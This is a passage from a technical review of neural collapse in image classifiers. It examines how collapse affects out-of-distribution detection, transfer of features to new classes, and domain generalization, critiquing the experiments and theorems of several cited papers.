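They trained ResNet-50 networks on eight single-domain datasets, starting from ImageNet weights, and held out about a third of the classes in each. The held-out classes served as unfamiliar inputs from the same domain. The unfamiliar inputs from other domains were handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenes, three sets of everyday objects and chest X-rays.

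They reverse the usual definition of FPR95. Their threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs, and FPR95 is the share of ID inputs it wrongly flags. Lower is still better and chance is still 95%, but the numbers aren't directly comparable with those in most papers. Their effective rank also differs from RankMe because it uses the eigenvalues of the feature covariance.

The table gives the geometry of the ordinary networks and their FPR95 on other domains. The number after each arrow is for the teacher-guided training described below. The within-class share is the fraction of all feature variance that lies within classes.

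| Dataset | Training classes | Training images | Effective rank | Within-class share | Nearest neighbour, FPR95 | Mahalanobis, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon (tissue slides) | 6 | 46,650 | 5.2 | 0.009 | 13.3 → 2.3 | 12.7 → 0.7 |
| Fashion (clothing) | 7 | 31,500 | 6.2 | 0.028 | 14.9 → 8.5 | 6.3 → 2.7 |
| Food (photographs) | 67 | 50,250 | 65.3 | 0.020 | 62.8 → 50.5 | 52.2 → 35.2 |
| Tissue (kidney cells) | 5 | 108,060 | 5.3 | 0.072 | 31.5 → 17.9 | 3.7 → 0.9 |
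| Yoga (poses) | 4 | 2,307 | 4.5 | 0.651 | 33.9 → 28.3 | 30.2 → 31.7 |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 7 | 14,625 | 8.1 | 0.065 | 31.4 → 4.7 | 13.7 → 1.8 |
| Garbage (waste) | 6 | 2,310 | 79.0 | 0.772 | 31.8 → 29.2 | 14.5 → 17.9 |
| Rock (geology) | 5 | 1,245 | 307.9 | 0.895 | 60.4 → 40.4 | 46.5 → 33.9 |

In six datasets the effective rank is close to the number of classes, as the theory predicts. Yoga is a doubtful member of this group, because 65% of its variance lies within classes. Its features vary along few directions but don't form tight clusters relative to their total spread.

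Rock and Garbage serve as controls. Yang and colleagues attribute their high rank to the variety of images within each class. But Rock, Garbage and Yoga are also by far the three smallest training sets. Every network trained for 300 epochs with batches of 256, which gave roughly 1,500 weight updates for Rock and over 120,000 for Tissue. Rock's features may have stayed spread out because training had barely begun to collapse them.

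The controls, Rock and Garbage, don't show the expected benefit either. If collapse causes distance scores to fail, these scores should do better on the controls than on the six collapsed datasets, but for the ordinary networks in the table they do worse on average. Nearest neighbour has an average FPR95 of 46% on the controls and 31% on the collapsed datasets, and the Mahalanobis score has 31% and 20%. The comparison is confounded because Rock is a hard dataset, with a test accuracy of only 67%, but it doesn't support the theory.

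A more direct test measures the squared length of the residual, the part of each feature that lies outside the class subspace. In 38 of 40 training runs with ordinary cross-entropy, OOD inputs had larger residuals than ID inputs. Yang and colleagues had predicted this result and count it as support. It fits poorly with the theorem, which requires small residuals for both groups, but both can hold if the OOD residuals are small yet still larger than the ID ones. The paper gives only the counts of runs, so the size of the difference is unclear.

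A tiny difference can be enough for detection because FPR95 depends only on how the scores rank inputs. Multiplying every feature by 0.01 makes $W_1$ a hundred times smaller but leaves FPR95 unchanged. A small bound on $W_1$ therefore doesn't imply poor detection unless the scores of familiar inputs vary much more than the bound.

For example, suppose two numbers represent each cat. The first has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, and the second has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. A truck lands at (1, 0.1). Its ordinary distance from the cat mean is 0.1, closer than most cats, so a score based on that distance accepts it. The Mahalanobis score flags the truck because it scales each number by its spread, and the truck's second number is 10 standard deviations from the mean. Engineers often add a constant to the variances to keep the calculation stable. With a constant of 0.01, the truck's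 squared Mahalanobis distance falls from 100 to about 1, and the score no longer flags it. Yang and colleagues use this effect to argue that the Mahalanobis score must fail as well, but how badly it fails depends on the size of the constant.

In their results, the signal often seems to survive. On Tissue, one of the collapsed datasets, the energy score had an FPR95 of 79% on other domains, while the Mahalanobis score had 3.7% with the same networks. On Colon the figures were 71% and 13%. The ordinary networks therefore kept enough information to detect most of these inputs, even though the energy score, which uses only the logits, missed most of them.

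### Restoring the residual with a teacher

Yang and colleagues then tried to put domain information back. Their teacher is DINOv2, a vision model that Meta released in 2023 and trained without labels on a broad mix of images. They keep it frozen, and for each training image they take its feature $u$, subtract the global mean $\mu$, and remove the directions that separate the training classes:

$$u_{\mathrm{dom}} = (I - P_{\mathrm{cls}})(u - \mu)$$

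The remainder describes how images differ for reasons other than class. A small extra network on top of the ResNet-50's last feature learns to predict $u_{\mathrm{dom}}$, and the training loss is cross-entropy plus one minus the cosine between the prediction and $u_{\mathrm{dom}}$. The teacher and the extra network are used only during training, so the method adds no computation when the classifier runs. It also uses no OOD images.

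On other domains, the abstract reports that average FPR95 fell by 11.61 points for the Mahalanobis score, 10.78 for ViM (which combines the logits with the length of the residual), and 12.87 for nearest neighbour. The results table instead gives a fall of 12.27 points for nearest neighbour, from 34.98% to 22.71%. It matches the abstract for the Mahalanobis score, with a fall from 25.55% to 13.94%, but the individual dataset results average to a smaller fall, from 22.5% to 15.6%. The improvement looks real, though about 7 points may be a better estimate than 11.61 for the Mahalanobis score.

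Detection of held-out classes also improved, and the Mahalanobis FPR95 fell from 70.1% to 59.1%. Accuracy rose on five of the eight datasets, by as much as 7.7 points on Rock, and fell by 4.1 points on Yoga. On Fashion, the energy score became much worse at detecting inputs from other domains, and its FPR95 rose from 15.8% to 53.7%. Yang and colleagues suggest that spreading the variance over more directions can weaken the separation that logit scores rely on.

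They state that FPR95 falls in proportion to the gain in effective rank, and support this with a chart of five datasets. Yoga isn't among the five. Its effective rank rose from 4.5 to 47, but its Mahalanobis FPR95 also rose slightly. Rock, the least collapsed dataset, improved by 20 points with nearest neighbour, more than every collapsed dataset except EuroSAT. The results suggest that what the teacher adds helps, but they don't establish that it helps by reversing collapse.

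### Missing information or faint information?

The same group had made a stronger claim three months earlier. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, argue that single-domain training removes domain information altogether. Their proof uses mutual information, written $I(a;b)$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another and is zero when the two are independent. They treat each input $x$ as a pair of independent parts, domain features $x_d$ and class features $x_y$. They also assume that training chooses the representation $z$ to minimize

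$$I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y)$$

This objective penalizes the information $z$ keeps about the input and rewards the information $z$ keeps about the label $y$. Because the input's two parts, $x_y$ and $x_d$, are independent, $I(x;z)$ is at least $I(x_y;z) + I(x_d;z)$. Domain information therefore adds to the penalty without helping to predict the label, so the best $z$ has $I(x_d;z) = 0$.

Ordinary training doesn't minimize this objective exactly, as they acknowledge. A second gap is that mutual information is an average over the training distribution. If every training image has the same look, $x_d$ is constant and $I(x_d;z)$ is zero for any network, even one whose features would change drastically on a new kind of image. So zero mutual information on the training data doesn't imply that the network gives chest X-rays and colon slides the same features.

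The experiments cover eleven single-domain datasets. With a ResNet-50 trained on Colon, the maximum softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 53.0% over eight sets of images from other domains. (The abstract gives 53% as the result for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but the result for MNIST alone is 38.2%.) The paper then adds a filter in front of the detector. The filter measures each input's nearest-neighbour distance in the features of a frozen DINOv2, flags any input further out than 99% of the training images, and passes the rest to the original detector.

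On average over ten datasets, the filter lowered nearest neighbour's FPR95 on other domains from 25.8% to 2.5%, but its FPR95 on held-out classes stayed at about 64%. The Rock dataset, which is not in the average, improved only from 61.8% to 52.5%, because unusual training images such as a marble countertop made the filter's threshold too loose.

The filter shows that DINOv2 has domain information that is useful for detection, but not that the ResNet-50 has lost it. Yang and colleagues state that they don't measure $I(x_d;z)$ directly and that a network could retain domain information that a detector uses badly. The Tissue and Colon results fit that possibility.

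In *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) start from the same possibility. They argue that collapse concentrates so much variance in a few directions that ordinary distances hide small but informative differences in the other directions, and they call this dominance semantic hegemony. In a WideResNet-28-10, another standard image network, the variance in the main directions was 28 times the remaining variance after training on CIFAR-10 and 490 times after training on CIFAR-100.

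Their method needs no retraining. It scales each feature to length 1, uses principal component analysis to separate the main directions from the residual, and finds the nearest-neighbour distance in each part. It then subtracts the mean of the training distances from each distance, divides by their standard deviation, and averages the two results. Dividing by the standard deviation lets even a small residual affect the score. In effect, the truck in the earlier example is again 10 standard deviations away instead of 0.1.

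Compared with plain nearest neighbour, this lowered the CIFAR-100 network's FPR95 from 31.3% to 2.3% on MNIST and from 36.8% to 26.7% on average over seven OOD datasets. The MNIST failure was specific to the nearest-neighbour score, since the energy score had an FPR95 of 0.01% with the same network. The gains vary between networks. With a DenseNet-101, the new score was worse than nearest neighbour on MNIST (5.5% against 1.6%) but better on average. On ImageNet, its average of 54.6% beat nearest neighbour's 57.1%, but ReAct, an older method that clips unusually large feature values, reached 53.6%.

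Peng and colleagues also tested CIFAR-100 images with added Gaussian noise. They highlight a rise in AUROC from 79.7% to 94.9%, but the 79.7% is for maximum softmax probability, and plain nearest neighbour already reached 93.4%.

In their theorem, collapse is an advantage. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the score on familiar inputs and $\Delta$ the gap between the average scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. With the threshold halfway across the gap, the detector mistakenly flags at most $4\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ of familiar inputs. At $\Delta = 0.1$, halving $\sigma$ from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers this limit from 16% to 4%. This is the cluster-tightening argument again, and it still assumes that the gap exists. The proof also doesn't limit the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector misses, because some of them can score like familiar inputs even when the averages differ.

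### Forcing the clusters tighter

CenterLoss allows a direct test of the effect of tightness, because it penalizes the distance between each feature and the centre of its class during training. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss. Adding it raised accuracy but lowered the average AUROC from 0.9483 to 0.9366. Ray attributes the drop in AUROC to clusters so tight that they shrink the margins between classes and distort the covariance.

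This small drop in AUROC is weak evidence about tight clusters in general, because it is only 1.2 points on one training dataset and the detector has a lot fitted on top of the features. The detector joins features from an early and a late layer, scales them to length 1, and feeds the Mahalanobis distance, a cosine similarity and the entropy of the predictions into a small network that learns to tell ID from OOD inputs. Ray trained that network on 5,000 images from the SVHN test set and then evaluated it on the other 21,032 SVHN images, along with CIFAR-100 classes and random noise, so the detector had already been trained on examples of one of its test categories.

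### What decides whether collapse helps or harms

The DINOv2 teacher's frozen features were much better for detecting images from other domains than held-out classes from the same domain. With the Mahalanobis score, FPR95 was 1.09% for other domains and 81.21% for held-out classes. On Colon, FPR95 for held-out tissue types was 100%. Features learned without labels can distinguish tissue slides from other images without separating one type of tissue from another.

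Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the same DINOv2 model on each dataset with ordinary cross-entropy. The Mahalanobis FPR95 fell from 81.2% to 68.3% for held-out classes but rose from 1.1% to 22.3% for other domains. Because the architecture, starting weights and score are the same, this is good evidence that supervised training on one domain helps detect new classes but hurts detection of new domains. It doesn't prove that tighter clusters are the reason, because fine-tuning changes much else about the features.

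The harm also depends on how far the new domain is from the old one. After fine-tuning on Colon, Tissue, EuroSAT or Fashion, which each consist of images from one type of sensor or catalogue, the FPR95 on other domains stayed below 5%. It rose to between 29% and 60% after fine-tuning on Food, Yoga, Garbage or Rock, which consist of ordinary photographs. Most of the OOD sets contain everyday scenes and objects, which look more like photographs of food than like microscope slides.

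Diverse training data should reduce the problem, because then the look of an image helps predict its class. A network that has to separate frogs from trucks, as in CIFAR-10, benefits from representing foliage and metal. This may be why speeding up collapse helped detection in Haas and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. None of these studies varied diversity while holding the number of images and the amount of training fixed, so its effect is an inference.

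The choice of score can reverse the result. On Tissue, the energy score failed to detect inputs from other domains, but the Mahalanobis score worked. For Peng and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network tested on MNIST, the energy score was nearly perfect and the Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 100%. The energy score uses only the logits, which mostly reflect the class subspace, so the MNIST digits must have differed from the CIFAR-100 images in that subspace. On Tissue, much of the evidence probably lay in the residual. A detector that uses only the logits may fail when collapse is strong and the new inputs overlap with familiar ones in the class subspace. A distance score can still detect them from the residual if some difference survives there and the score gives enough weight to directions in which familiar features barely vary.

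## What does collapse discard that new tasks need?

Harun and colleagues also claim that stronger collapse makes a layer's features worse for transfer to novel classes. The mechanism is closely related to feature overlap. Representing differences between images of the same class does little to lower the training loss, but those differences may be what separates the new classes.

### What a fully collapsed feature can hold

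In a fully collapsed network with 100 classes and 512-dimensional features, the centred features span only 99 dimensions, so a probe gets no information from the other 413.

Counting directions understates the loss. Features that vary freely along 99 directions can carry plenty of information, but under full collapse there are just 100 different features. Each one identifies only the class the network assigned to the image, which amounts to at most $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits.

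Suppose a network learns to tell dogs from cats. The training photographs show collies, Labradors, Persian cats and Siamese cats in equal numbers, but each is labelled only "dog" or "cat". The network maps every cat to +1 and every dog to −1. If we then train a linear probe on this feature to name the breed, it must give collies and Labradors the same answer, which is right for at most half of them. The same is true of the cats, so the probe's accuracy can't exceed 50%, however many labelled photographs it gets.

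A second network might have an extra number for coat length, +1 for collies and Persians and −1 for Labradors and Siamese. A probe on the two numbers can distinguish all four breeds. Coat length doesn't help separate these dogs from these cats, so weight decay tends to shrink that number, but training may not remove it completely.

NC1 doesn't measure variation in directions where the class means are the same. Dogs and cats have the same average coat length, so NC1 can't be used to tell the two networks apart. A network can have a low NC1 whether it keeps or loses information about breed.

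*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran) makes a similar argument with ten kinds of image sorted into "animals" and "objects". If a two-class network maps every image to one of two points, a classifier using those features can predict at most two of the ten kinds, so its accuracy can't exceed 20%.

This ceiling applies only if new images collapse as fully as training images, and Hui and colleagues found that they don't. They trained networks on five image datasets well past zero training error. In every case, the test images stayed clearly spread out within their classes, much more than the training images did. They also argue that new images can't collapse perfectly. If every new image landed on the mean of its correct class, a network trained on only ten images would already have learned the best possible classifier.

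Measuring how much information real networks lose therefore takes experiments. Hui and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to separate four kinds of vehicle from four kinds of animal in CIFAR-10, saved copies at several points during training, and fine-tuned each copy to distinguish all eight kinds. Copies with more collapse on the training images were less accurate after fine-tuning. The same pattern appeared in a small network that first learned odd against even digits and then all ten digits. This evidence is suggestive but confounded, because the more collapsed copies had usually also trained for longer. Hui and colleagues also chose each copy's learning rate by its test accuracy, and the digit experiment used only 100 test images.

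### Losses that separate classes more and transfer less

A larger experiment varies collapse through the training loss. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine losses, eight networks for each. They then froze the networks and trained linear classifiers on the last-layer features for eight other datasets. They measured the separation of the ImageNet classes by

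$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between two images of the same class, and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average between any two images. If images of the same class are 0.3 apart on average and arbitrary images are 0.5 apart, $R^2$ is 0.4. A higher $R^2$ means stronger collapse, and full collapse gives 1. Unlike NC1, $R^2$ includes spread in every direction.

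The table orders the losses by class separation. Accuracies are in percent, and the last three columns give the accuracy of the frozen features on foods, car models, and cat and dog breeds.

| Training loss | Class separation $R^2$ | ImageNet | Food | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.349 | 77.0 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 92.0 |
| Label smoothing (softened target labels) | 0.420 | 77.6 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 92.9 |
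| Separate yes-or-no loss per class | 0.427 | 77.9 | 73.4 | 56.1 | 92.5 |
| Dropout (randomly zeroed features) | 0.461 | 77.5 | 72.6 | 54.7 | 92.6 |
| Logits scaled to a fixed length | 0.517 | 77.8 | 66.3 | 45.4 | 92.0 |
| Extra penalty on the head's weights | 0.572 | 77.7 | 70.6 | 50.3 | 92.4 |
| Penalty on large logits | 0.601 | 77.7 | 68.1 | 48.3 | 92.3 |
| Cosine softmax (logits from angles only) | 0.641 | 77.9 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 91.1 |
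| Squared error | 0.845 | 77.2 | 39.8 | 15.3 | 84.7 |

Of the nine losses, ordinary cross-entropy had the lowest ImageNet accuracy and the most transferable features. The rank correlation between class separation and average transfer accuracy across the losses was −0.93.

The nine losses differ in many ways besides class separation, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied just the temperature in one loss, cosine softmax, which divides each cosine by the temperature before computing probabilities. Suppose an image's cosine is 0.3 with the correct class and 0.1 with each of the other 999. At a temperature of 0.01, the logits differ by 20 and the correct class gets a probability of almost 1. At 0.08, they differ by 2.5 and it gets about 1.2%. Training at the higher temperature therefore keeps pulling each image towards its class's weight vector.

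Raising the temperature from 0.01 to 0.08 increased class separation ($R^2$) from 0.236 to 0.770 and lowered accuracy on car models from 62.9% to 25.7%. Between 0.04 and 0.08, ImageNet accuracy stayed at about 77.6% while accuracy on cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. These results are better evidence than the comparison of nine losses that class separation reduces transfer, though temperature may have other effects.

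The Pets column barely changes until the last row. Of the 37 breeds in that dataset, 25 are also ImageNet classes, so a network trained on ImageNet has to keep them apart. When Kornblith and colleagues relearned the original 1,000 ImageNet classes from 40,000 images that the networks hadn't trained on, the features with greater class separation did better. They conclude that such features "overfit" to the training classes rather than to the individual training images.

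The damage is also confined to the late layers. Networks trained with different losses had similar features through roughly the first two-thirds of their layers and clearly different ones only after that. When Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on each new dataset, average accuracy was between 85.1% and 86.4% for every loss. The squared-error network's accuracy on cars rose from 15.3% with frozen features to 91.4% with fine-tuning. So collapse in the last layer matters most when engineers freeze the network and reuse that layer.

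### The tunnel effect

Compression can begin well before the last layer. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, trained linear probes at each layer of three types of image network. In a VGG-19 (a 19-layer network without a ResNet's shortcuts) trained on CIFAR-10, the probe at layer 7 reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. The later layers added little accuracy, but they reduced the rank of the features to about ten, the number of classes. Masarczyk and colleagues call the early layers the *extractor* and the later ones the *tunnel*.

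To test transfer, they trained probes for ten CIFAR-100 classes on the layers of networks that had learned CIFAR-10. In most cases, accuracy peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and then fell. A layer can't restore information about an image that the previous layer lost, but it can rearrange what remains so that a linear classifier can use it. In the extractor, this rearrangement raises accuracy more than the loss of information lowers it. By the start of the tunnel, a linear classifier can already separate the training classes, and further layers mostly remove variation that isn't needed to tell those classes apart.

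As with overlap, some of the information that appears lost may only have become faint. Masarczyk and colleagues count a direction towards the rank only if its singular value in the feature covariance exceeds a thousandth of the largest one. Because these values are variances, the count excludes any direction whose standard deviation is less than about 3% of the largest. Information about a breed could survive in such a direction, but a probe would have to give the direction a very large weight to use it.

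The rank of the deeper layers fell to near the number of classes within the first 75 training steps, long before the terminal phase. Low rank and tight clusters therefore needn't arise together.

Adding layers to a plain fully connected network lengthened only its tunnel. Training on fewer classes made the tunnel longer and transfer worse.

### What decides how strong the tunnel is

All those networks trained on small 32×32 images, most of them in ten classes. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, asked whether the effect holds more widely. (Three of the five authors later wrote the 2025 paper on detection and transfer.) They trained 64 networks, most of them on 100 ImageNet classes, and fitted 8,604 probes. Their main measure compares the last feature layer with the best layer:

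$$r = 100 \times \frac{a_p}{a_m}$$

Here $a_m$ is the highest probe accuracy at any layer on a new dataset and $a_p$ is the accuracy at the last feature layer. If the best layer reaches 60% and the last one 45%, the network retains 75% of its best accuracy. A tunnel counts as strong if the network retains less than 80%, and negligible if it retains at least 95%. Of the 64 networks, 39 had strong tunnels, 13 medium, 8 weak and 4 negligible. These counts don't estimate how common tunnels are in practice, because the networks include many deliberately unfavourable settings.

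The number of training classes had the largest influence on $r$. Splitting 10,000 training images into 100 classes instead of 10 greatly weakened the tunnel, while increasing the images per class from 100 to 700 had a much smaller effect. This agrees with the rank argument, since fully collapsed features can vary along only 9 directions with 10 classes but 99 with 100 classes.

The table gives the average share retained in their other comparisons.

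| Change | Share of best accuracy retained |
|---|---|
| Adding random crops and flips to the training images | 64.3% → 78.4% |
| Removing early pooling, so that layers keep more spatial detail | 64.9% → 84.4% |
| Deepening a VGG network from 11 to 17 layers | 89.2% → 69.4% |
| VGG-17 with small first filters → ResNet-18 with large ones | 76.7% → 66.7% |
| VGG-11 → ResNet-34, with 2.3 times as many weights per training image | 87.2% → 62.8% |

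The last two rows each change several things at once. For example, ResNet-34 is also three times as deep as VGG-11, so that row can't separate the effect of extra weights from that of depth.

The evidence on resolution is weaker than the abstract suggests. Increasing image size from 32×32 to 64×64 had a negligible effect on the share retained, and increasing it to 224×224 had a small one. Resolution had a large effect on a different measure, which multiplies accuracy on the training classes by accuracy on the new ones after subtracting chance from each. A network can improve on that measure by having better features at every layer, without a shorter tunnel.

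The 2024 experiments also contradict one of Masarczyk and colleagues' findings. In 2023, they trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, and trained a new linear classifier to recover the first task. The classifier reached 74.4% accuracy on the extractor's output but only 56.1% when the features also passed through the tunnel. Harun, Lee and colleagues found the opposite in a similar experiment with a ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes. On 32×32 images, keeping the tunnel from the first task gave 51.4% after fine-tuning, against 45.6% without it. In this richer task, the late layers had evidently learned something useful about the first 50 classes.

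They conclude that the extractor grows with the diversity of the training data, and that with enough diversity the tunnel disappears. Eight widely used networks pretrained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes mostly fit this: six had no tunnel, and the two ResNet-50 networks had weak ones. The rank limit is also less restrictive with 1,000 classes, whose means can span all 768 dimensions of a standard vision transformer's features but fewer than half of the 2,048 in a ResNet-50. The rank limit can't fully explain the ResNet-50 tunnels, though, because one of those two networks was trained without class labels.

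### Newer tests in larger pretrained models

Work from 2025 and 2026 finds that the last layer is often not the best one for new tasks, even in models that never learned to sort images into classes. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compares all layers of three language models on a benchmark of text tasks. In nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. The limit of $C-1$ directions can't explain this, because a language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible next words or word pieces, usually far more than its features have dimensions. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) lists similar findings for vision models that learned to colour photographs or to predict parts of an image. Late layers seem to specialize in the training objective, and neural collapse would be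 the form this takes in a classifier.

Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, identify the shift between the pretraining data and the new data as the main reason deeper layers of pretrained vision transformers do worse. They also probed inside the layers. When the shift was large, the best features came from within the feedforward network, which processes each image patch separately. When it was small, the best features came from the attention module, which combines information across patches. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) likewise reports that the best layer to probe gets earlier as the shift grows.

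These results may explain why six of the eight ImageNet networks tested in 2024 showed no tunnel. The new datasets in those tests mostly contained photographs of animals, flowers, vehicles and everyday objects, similar to those in ImageNet. The same networks might have shown tunnels on medical scans.

### The case that collapse helps transfer

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They measure collapse between two classes $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ by

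$$V(Q_1, Q_2) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q_1) + \mathrm{Var}(Q_2)}{2\,\lVert \mu(Q_1) - \mu(Q_2) \rVert^2}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the average squared distance of a class's features from their mean $\mu$. The lower $V$ is, the stronger the collapse. Their argument has three steps. If $V$ is small on the training images, it is also small on new images of the same classes, up to an error that shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of images per class. If it is small across the training classes, it is small on average for new classes too, with an error that shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of training classes. And if it is small for the new classes, a few labelled examples are enough to classify them. For $k$ new classes with $n$ examples each, assigning each image to the nearest class average has an expected error of at most

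$$16\,(k-1)\,V\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

With five classes and five examples each, this is $76.8\,V$, which guarantees something only if $V$ is below about 0.013.

The first step appears to contradict Hui and colleagues, who found that test images don't collapse, meaning the spread of their features doesn't go to zero as training continues. But Hui and colleagues kept the number of training images fixed, while Galanti and colleagues let it grow, which narrows the gap between training and test images. Hui and colleagues also found that larger training sets gave tighter clusters on test images.

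The dispute over transfer concerns the second step, which requires the new classes to come from the same distribution as the training classes, as when someone draws both at random from one long list. "Collie" and "Labrador" subdivide one entry in the list that produced "dog" and "cat", so they are not random draws from it. The error term also divides by the smallest distance between the means of any two possible classes. If a network gives all dogs the same feature, the distance between collies and Labradors is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. Galanti and colleagues acknowledge they can't guarantee that this distance stays large.

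In the breed example, suppose the number that separates dogs from cats now varies within each breed, with a standard deviation of 0.1. In the network that keeps only this number, $V$ is 0.0025 between dogs and cats but infinite between collies and Labradors. In the network that also keeps coat length, $V$ is about 0.25 between dogs and cats, a hundred times larger, but 0.0025 between collies and Labradors. Collapse on the new classes helps transfer, but here the network that collapses more on its training classes does not collapse on the new ones at all.

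Experiments by Galanti and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained networks on between 5 and 60 classes and tested them on new ones, with five labelled examples per class. With more training classes, the training classes collapsed less, the new classes collapsed more, and accuracy on the new classes rose. Like the 2024 tunnel experiments, this supports training on many classes, but it doesn't support collapsing a given set of classes further. To avoid overfitting to the training images and classes, they also kept an earlier version of the network, chosen by its accuracy on test images of the training classes. This raised accuracy on new classes from Mini-ImageNet from 72.4% to 74.7%.

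### Few labels and many

The two sides also differ in how many labelled examples they used. Kornblith and colleagues trained probes on whole datasets, while Galanti and colleagues used one or five examples per class. Suppose a feature contains coat length, +1 for collies and −1 for Labradors, along with 100 other numbers with variance 1 that are unrelated to breed. A classifier averages the labelled photographs of each breed and assigns a new dog to the closer average. With one photograph per breed, it is wrong about 45% of the time, because the irrelevant numbers dominate the distances. With 100 per breed, the error falls to about 8%. A network that had collapsed the irrelevant numbers and kept coat length would need only one photograph per breed, but if it had collapsed coat length as well, no number of photographs would help.

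*Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) develops a similar idea for models that learn without labels. In its analysis, for a model to learn new classes from a few examples, the features within each class must vary little along the directions that separate the classes, but they need not cluster tightly in every direction. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026), a mathematical analysis of pretraining followed by a linear probe, also finds that some tasks benefit from low-dimensional features and others from detailed, high-dimensional ones.

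Earlier experiments with few labels gave conflicting results, which fits this explanation. Kornblith and colleagues cite one group that improved accuracy by increasing class separation and another that improved it by reducing class separation. Total class separation alone can't predict which change will help, because it doesn't distinguish a network that has discarded irrelevant variation from one that has discarded information about the breed.

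## Does collapse help or hurt when the classes stay the same but the images change?

Collapse discards differences between images of the same class. That information may be needed to recognize new classes, but losing it may do no harm when the classes stay the same. If a network gives every dog the same feature, whether the image is a photograph, a charcoal sketch or a cartoon, the original classifier head labels all three correctly without new training. Style variation within a class is a nuisance for covariate-shift generalization, so collapse ought to help.

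This argument needs the sketches to land on the dog point too, and a low NC1 on photographs doesn't ensure that.

### Collapse within one domain and across several

Suppose each image consists of two numbers, a shape $s$ (+1 for cats, −1 for dogs) and a background $g$ (+1 for a sofa, −1 for grass). The network's feature is $h = as + bg$. In the training photographs, every cat sits on a sofa and every dog stands on grass. Any $a$ and $b$ that add up to 1 then place all cats at +1 and all dogs at −1, so NC1 is zero.

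A dog on a sofa gets the feature $-a+b$. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the feature is −1 and the head correctly labels the image a dog. If $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.7$, the feature is +0.4 and the head labels the dog a cat. The two networks have collapsed equally on the training images, so NC1 is the same for both.

Suppose we add a second training domain with dogs on sofas and cats on grass. If all dogs have to share one point, $-a-b$ must equal $-a+b$, so $b = 0$ and the network has to ignore the background. If dogs only have to share a point within each domain, $b$ can be nonzero. For example, $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.7$ put all the dogs on grass at −1 and all the dogs on sofas at +0.4.

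Training on a single domain can still produce insensitivity to style, which Hong Yang's group treated as a detection failure. But the same insensitivity can help a tissue-slide classifier handle slides with a different stain.

### Aligning each class across domains

Bai, Ming and colleagues (2024), in *HYPO*, designed a training loss that asks for collapse across domains, though they don't use the term. They start from a quantity called intra-class variation. For a feature $\phi$ and a set of domains $\mathcal{E}$, it is

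$$\mathcal{V}(\phi,\mathcal{E}) = \max_{y}\; \sup_{e,e'\in\mathcal{E}} \rho\big(P(\phi^e \mid y),\, P(\phi^{e'} \mid y)\big)$$

where $\rho$ is a distance between probability distributions. In words, take the features of one class in two domains, measure how far apart the two distributions are, and keep the worst case over classes and pairs of domains. Variation is zero if dog photographs and dog sketches have the same distribution of features, even a broad one. Collapsing both onto one point is one way to get there.

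The loss works on features scaled to unit length. Each class $c$ has a prototype $\mu_c$, a running average of its features from all training domains. The main term is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(z_i^\top \mu_{c(i)}/\tau)}{\sum_{j} \exp(z_i^\top \mu_j/\tau)}$$

where $z_i$ is the feature of image $i$, $c(i)$ is its class and $\tau$ is a temperature, set to 0.1. This pulls every image towards the prototype of its class, whichever domain it comes from. A second term pushes the prototypes apart. Together the two terms ask for something close to NC1 and NC2 over the pooled domains. A new image gets the class of its nearest prototype.

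The theoretical case has two steps. The first is a 2021 theorem by Ye and colleagues about the gap between a classifier's risk in the worst of all possible domains and its risk in the worst training domain. For some constant $\alpha > 0$ and features with $d$ dimensions,

$$\text{gap} \;\le\; O\!\left(\big(\mathcal{V}^{\sup}\big)^{\alpha^2/(\alpha+d)^2}\right)$$

where $\mathcal{V}^{\sup}$ is the largest variation along any single direction of the features, measured on the training domains. The theorem covers only "learnable" problems, which roughly means that features that are stable across the training domains stay stable across unseen ones. In the second step, Bai and colleagues bound the variation itself. If the average cosine between features and their prototypes is at least $1-\varepsilon$, the variation is at most of order $\varepsilon^{1/3}$, plus terms for the number of images and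 the flexibility of the network. An average cosine of 0.999 gives $\varepsilon^{1/3} = 0.1$.

The direction of the argument is sensible, but the bound is very weak in practice. With $\alpha = 1$ and the 512-dimensional features used in the larger experiments, the exponent is about 0.000004, so cutting the variation a hundredfold would lower the bound by less than 0.002%. The exponent becomes useful only if $\alpha$ is comparable to $d$. The learnability condition also assumes much of what one would like to prove, which is that stability carries over to unseen domains.

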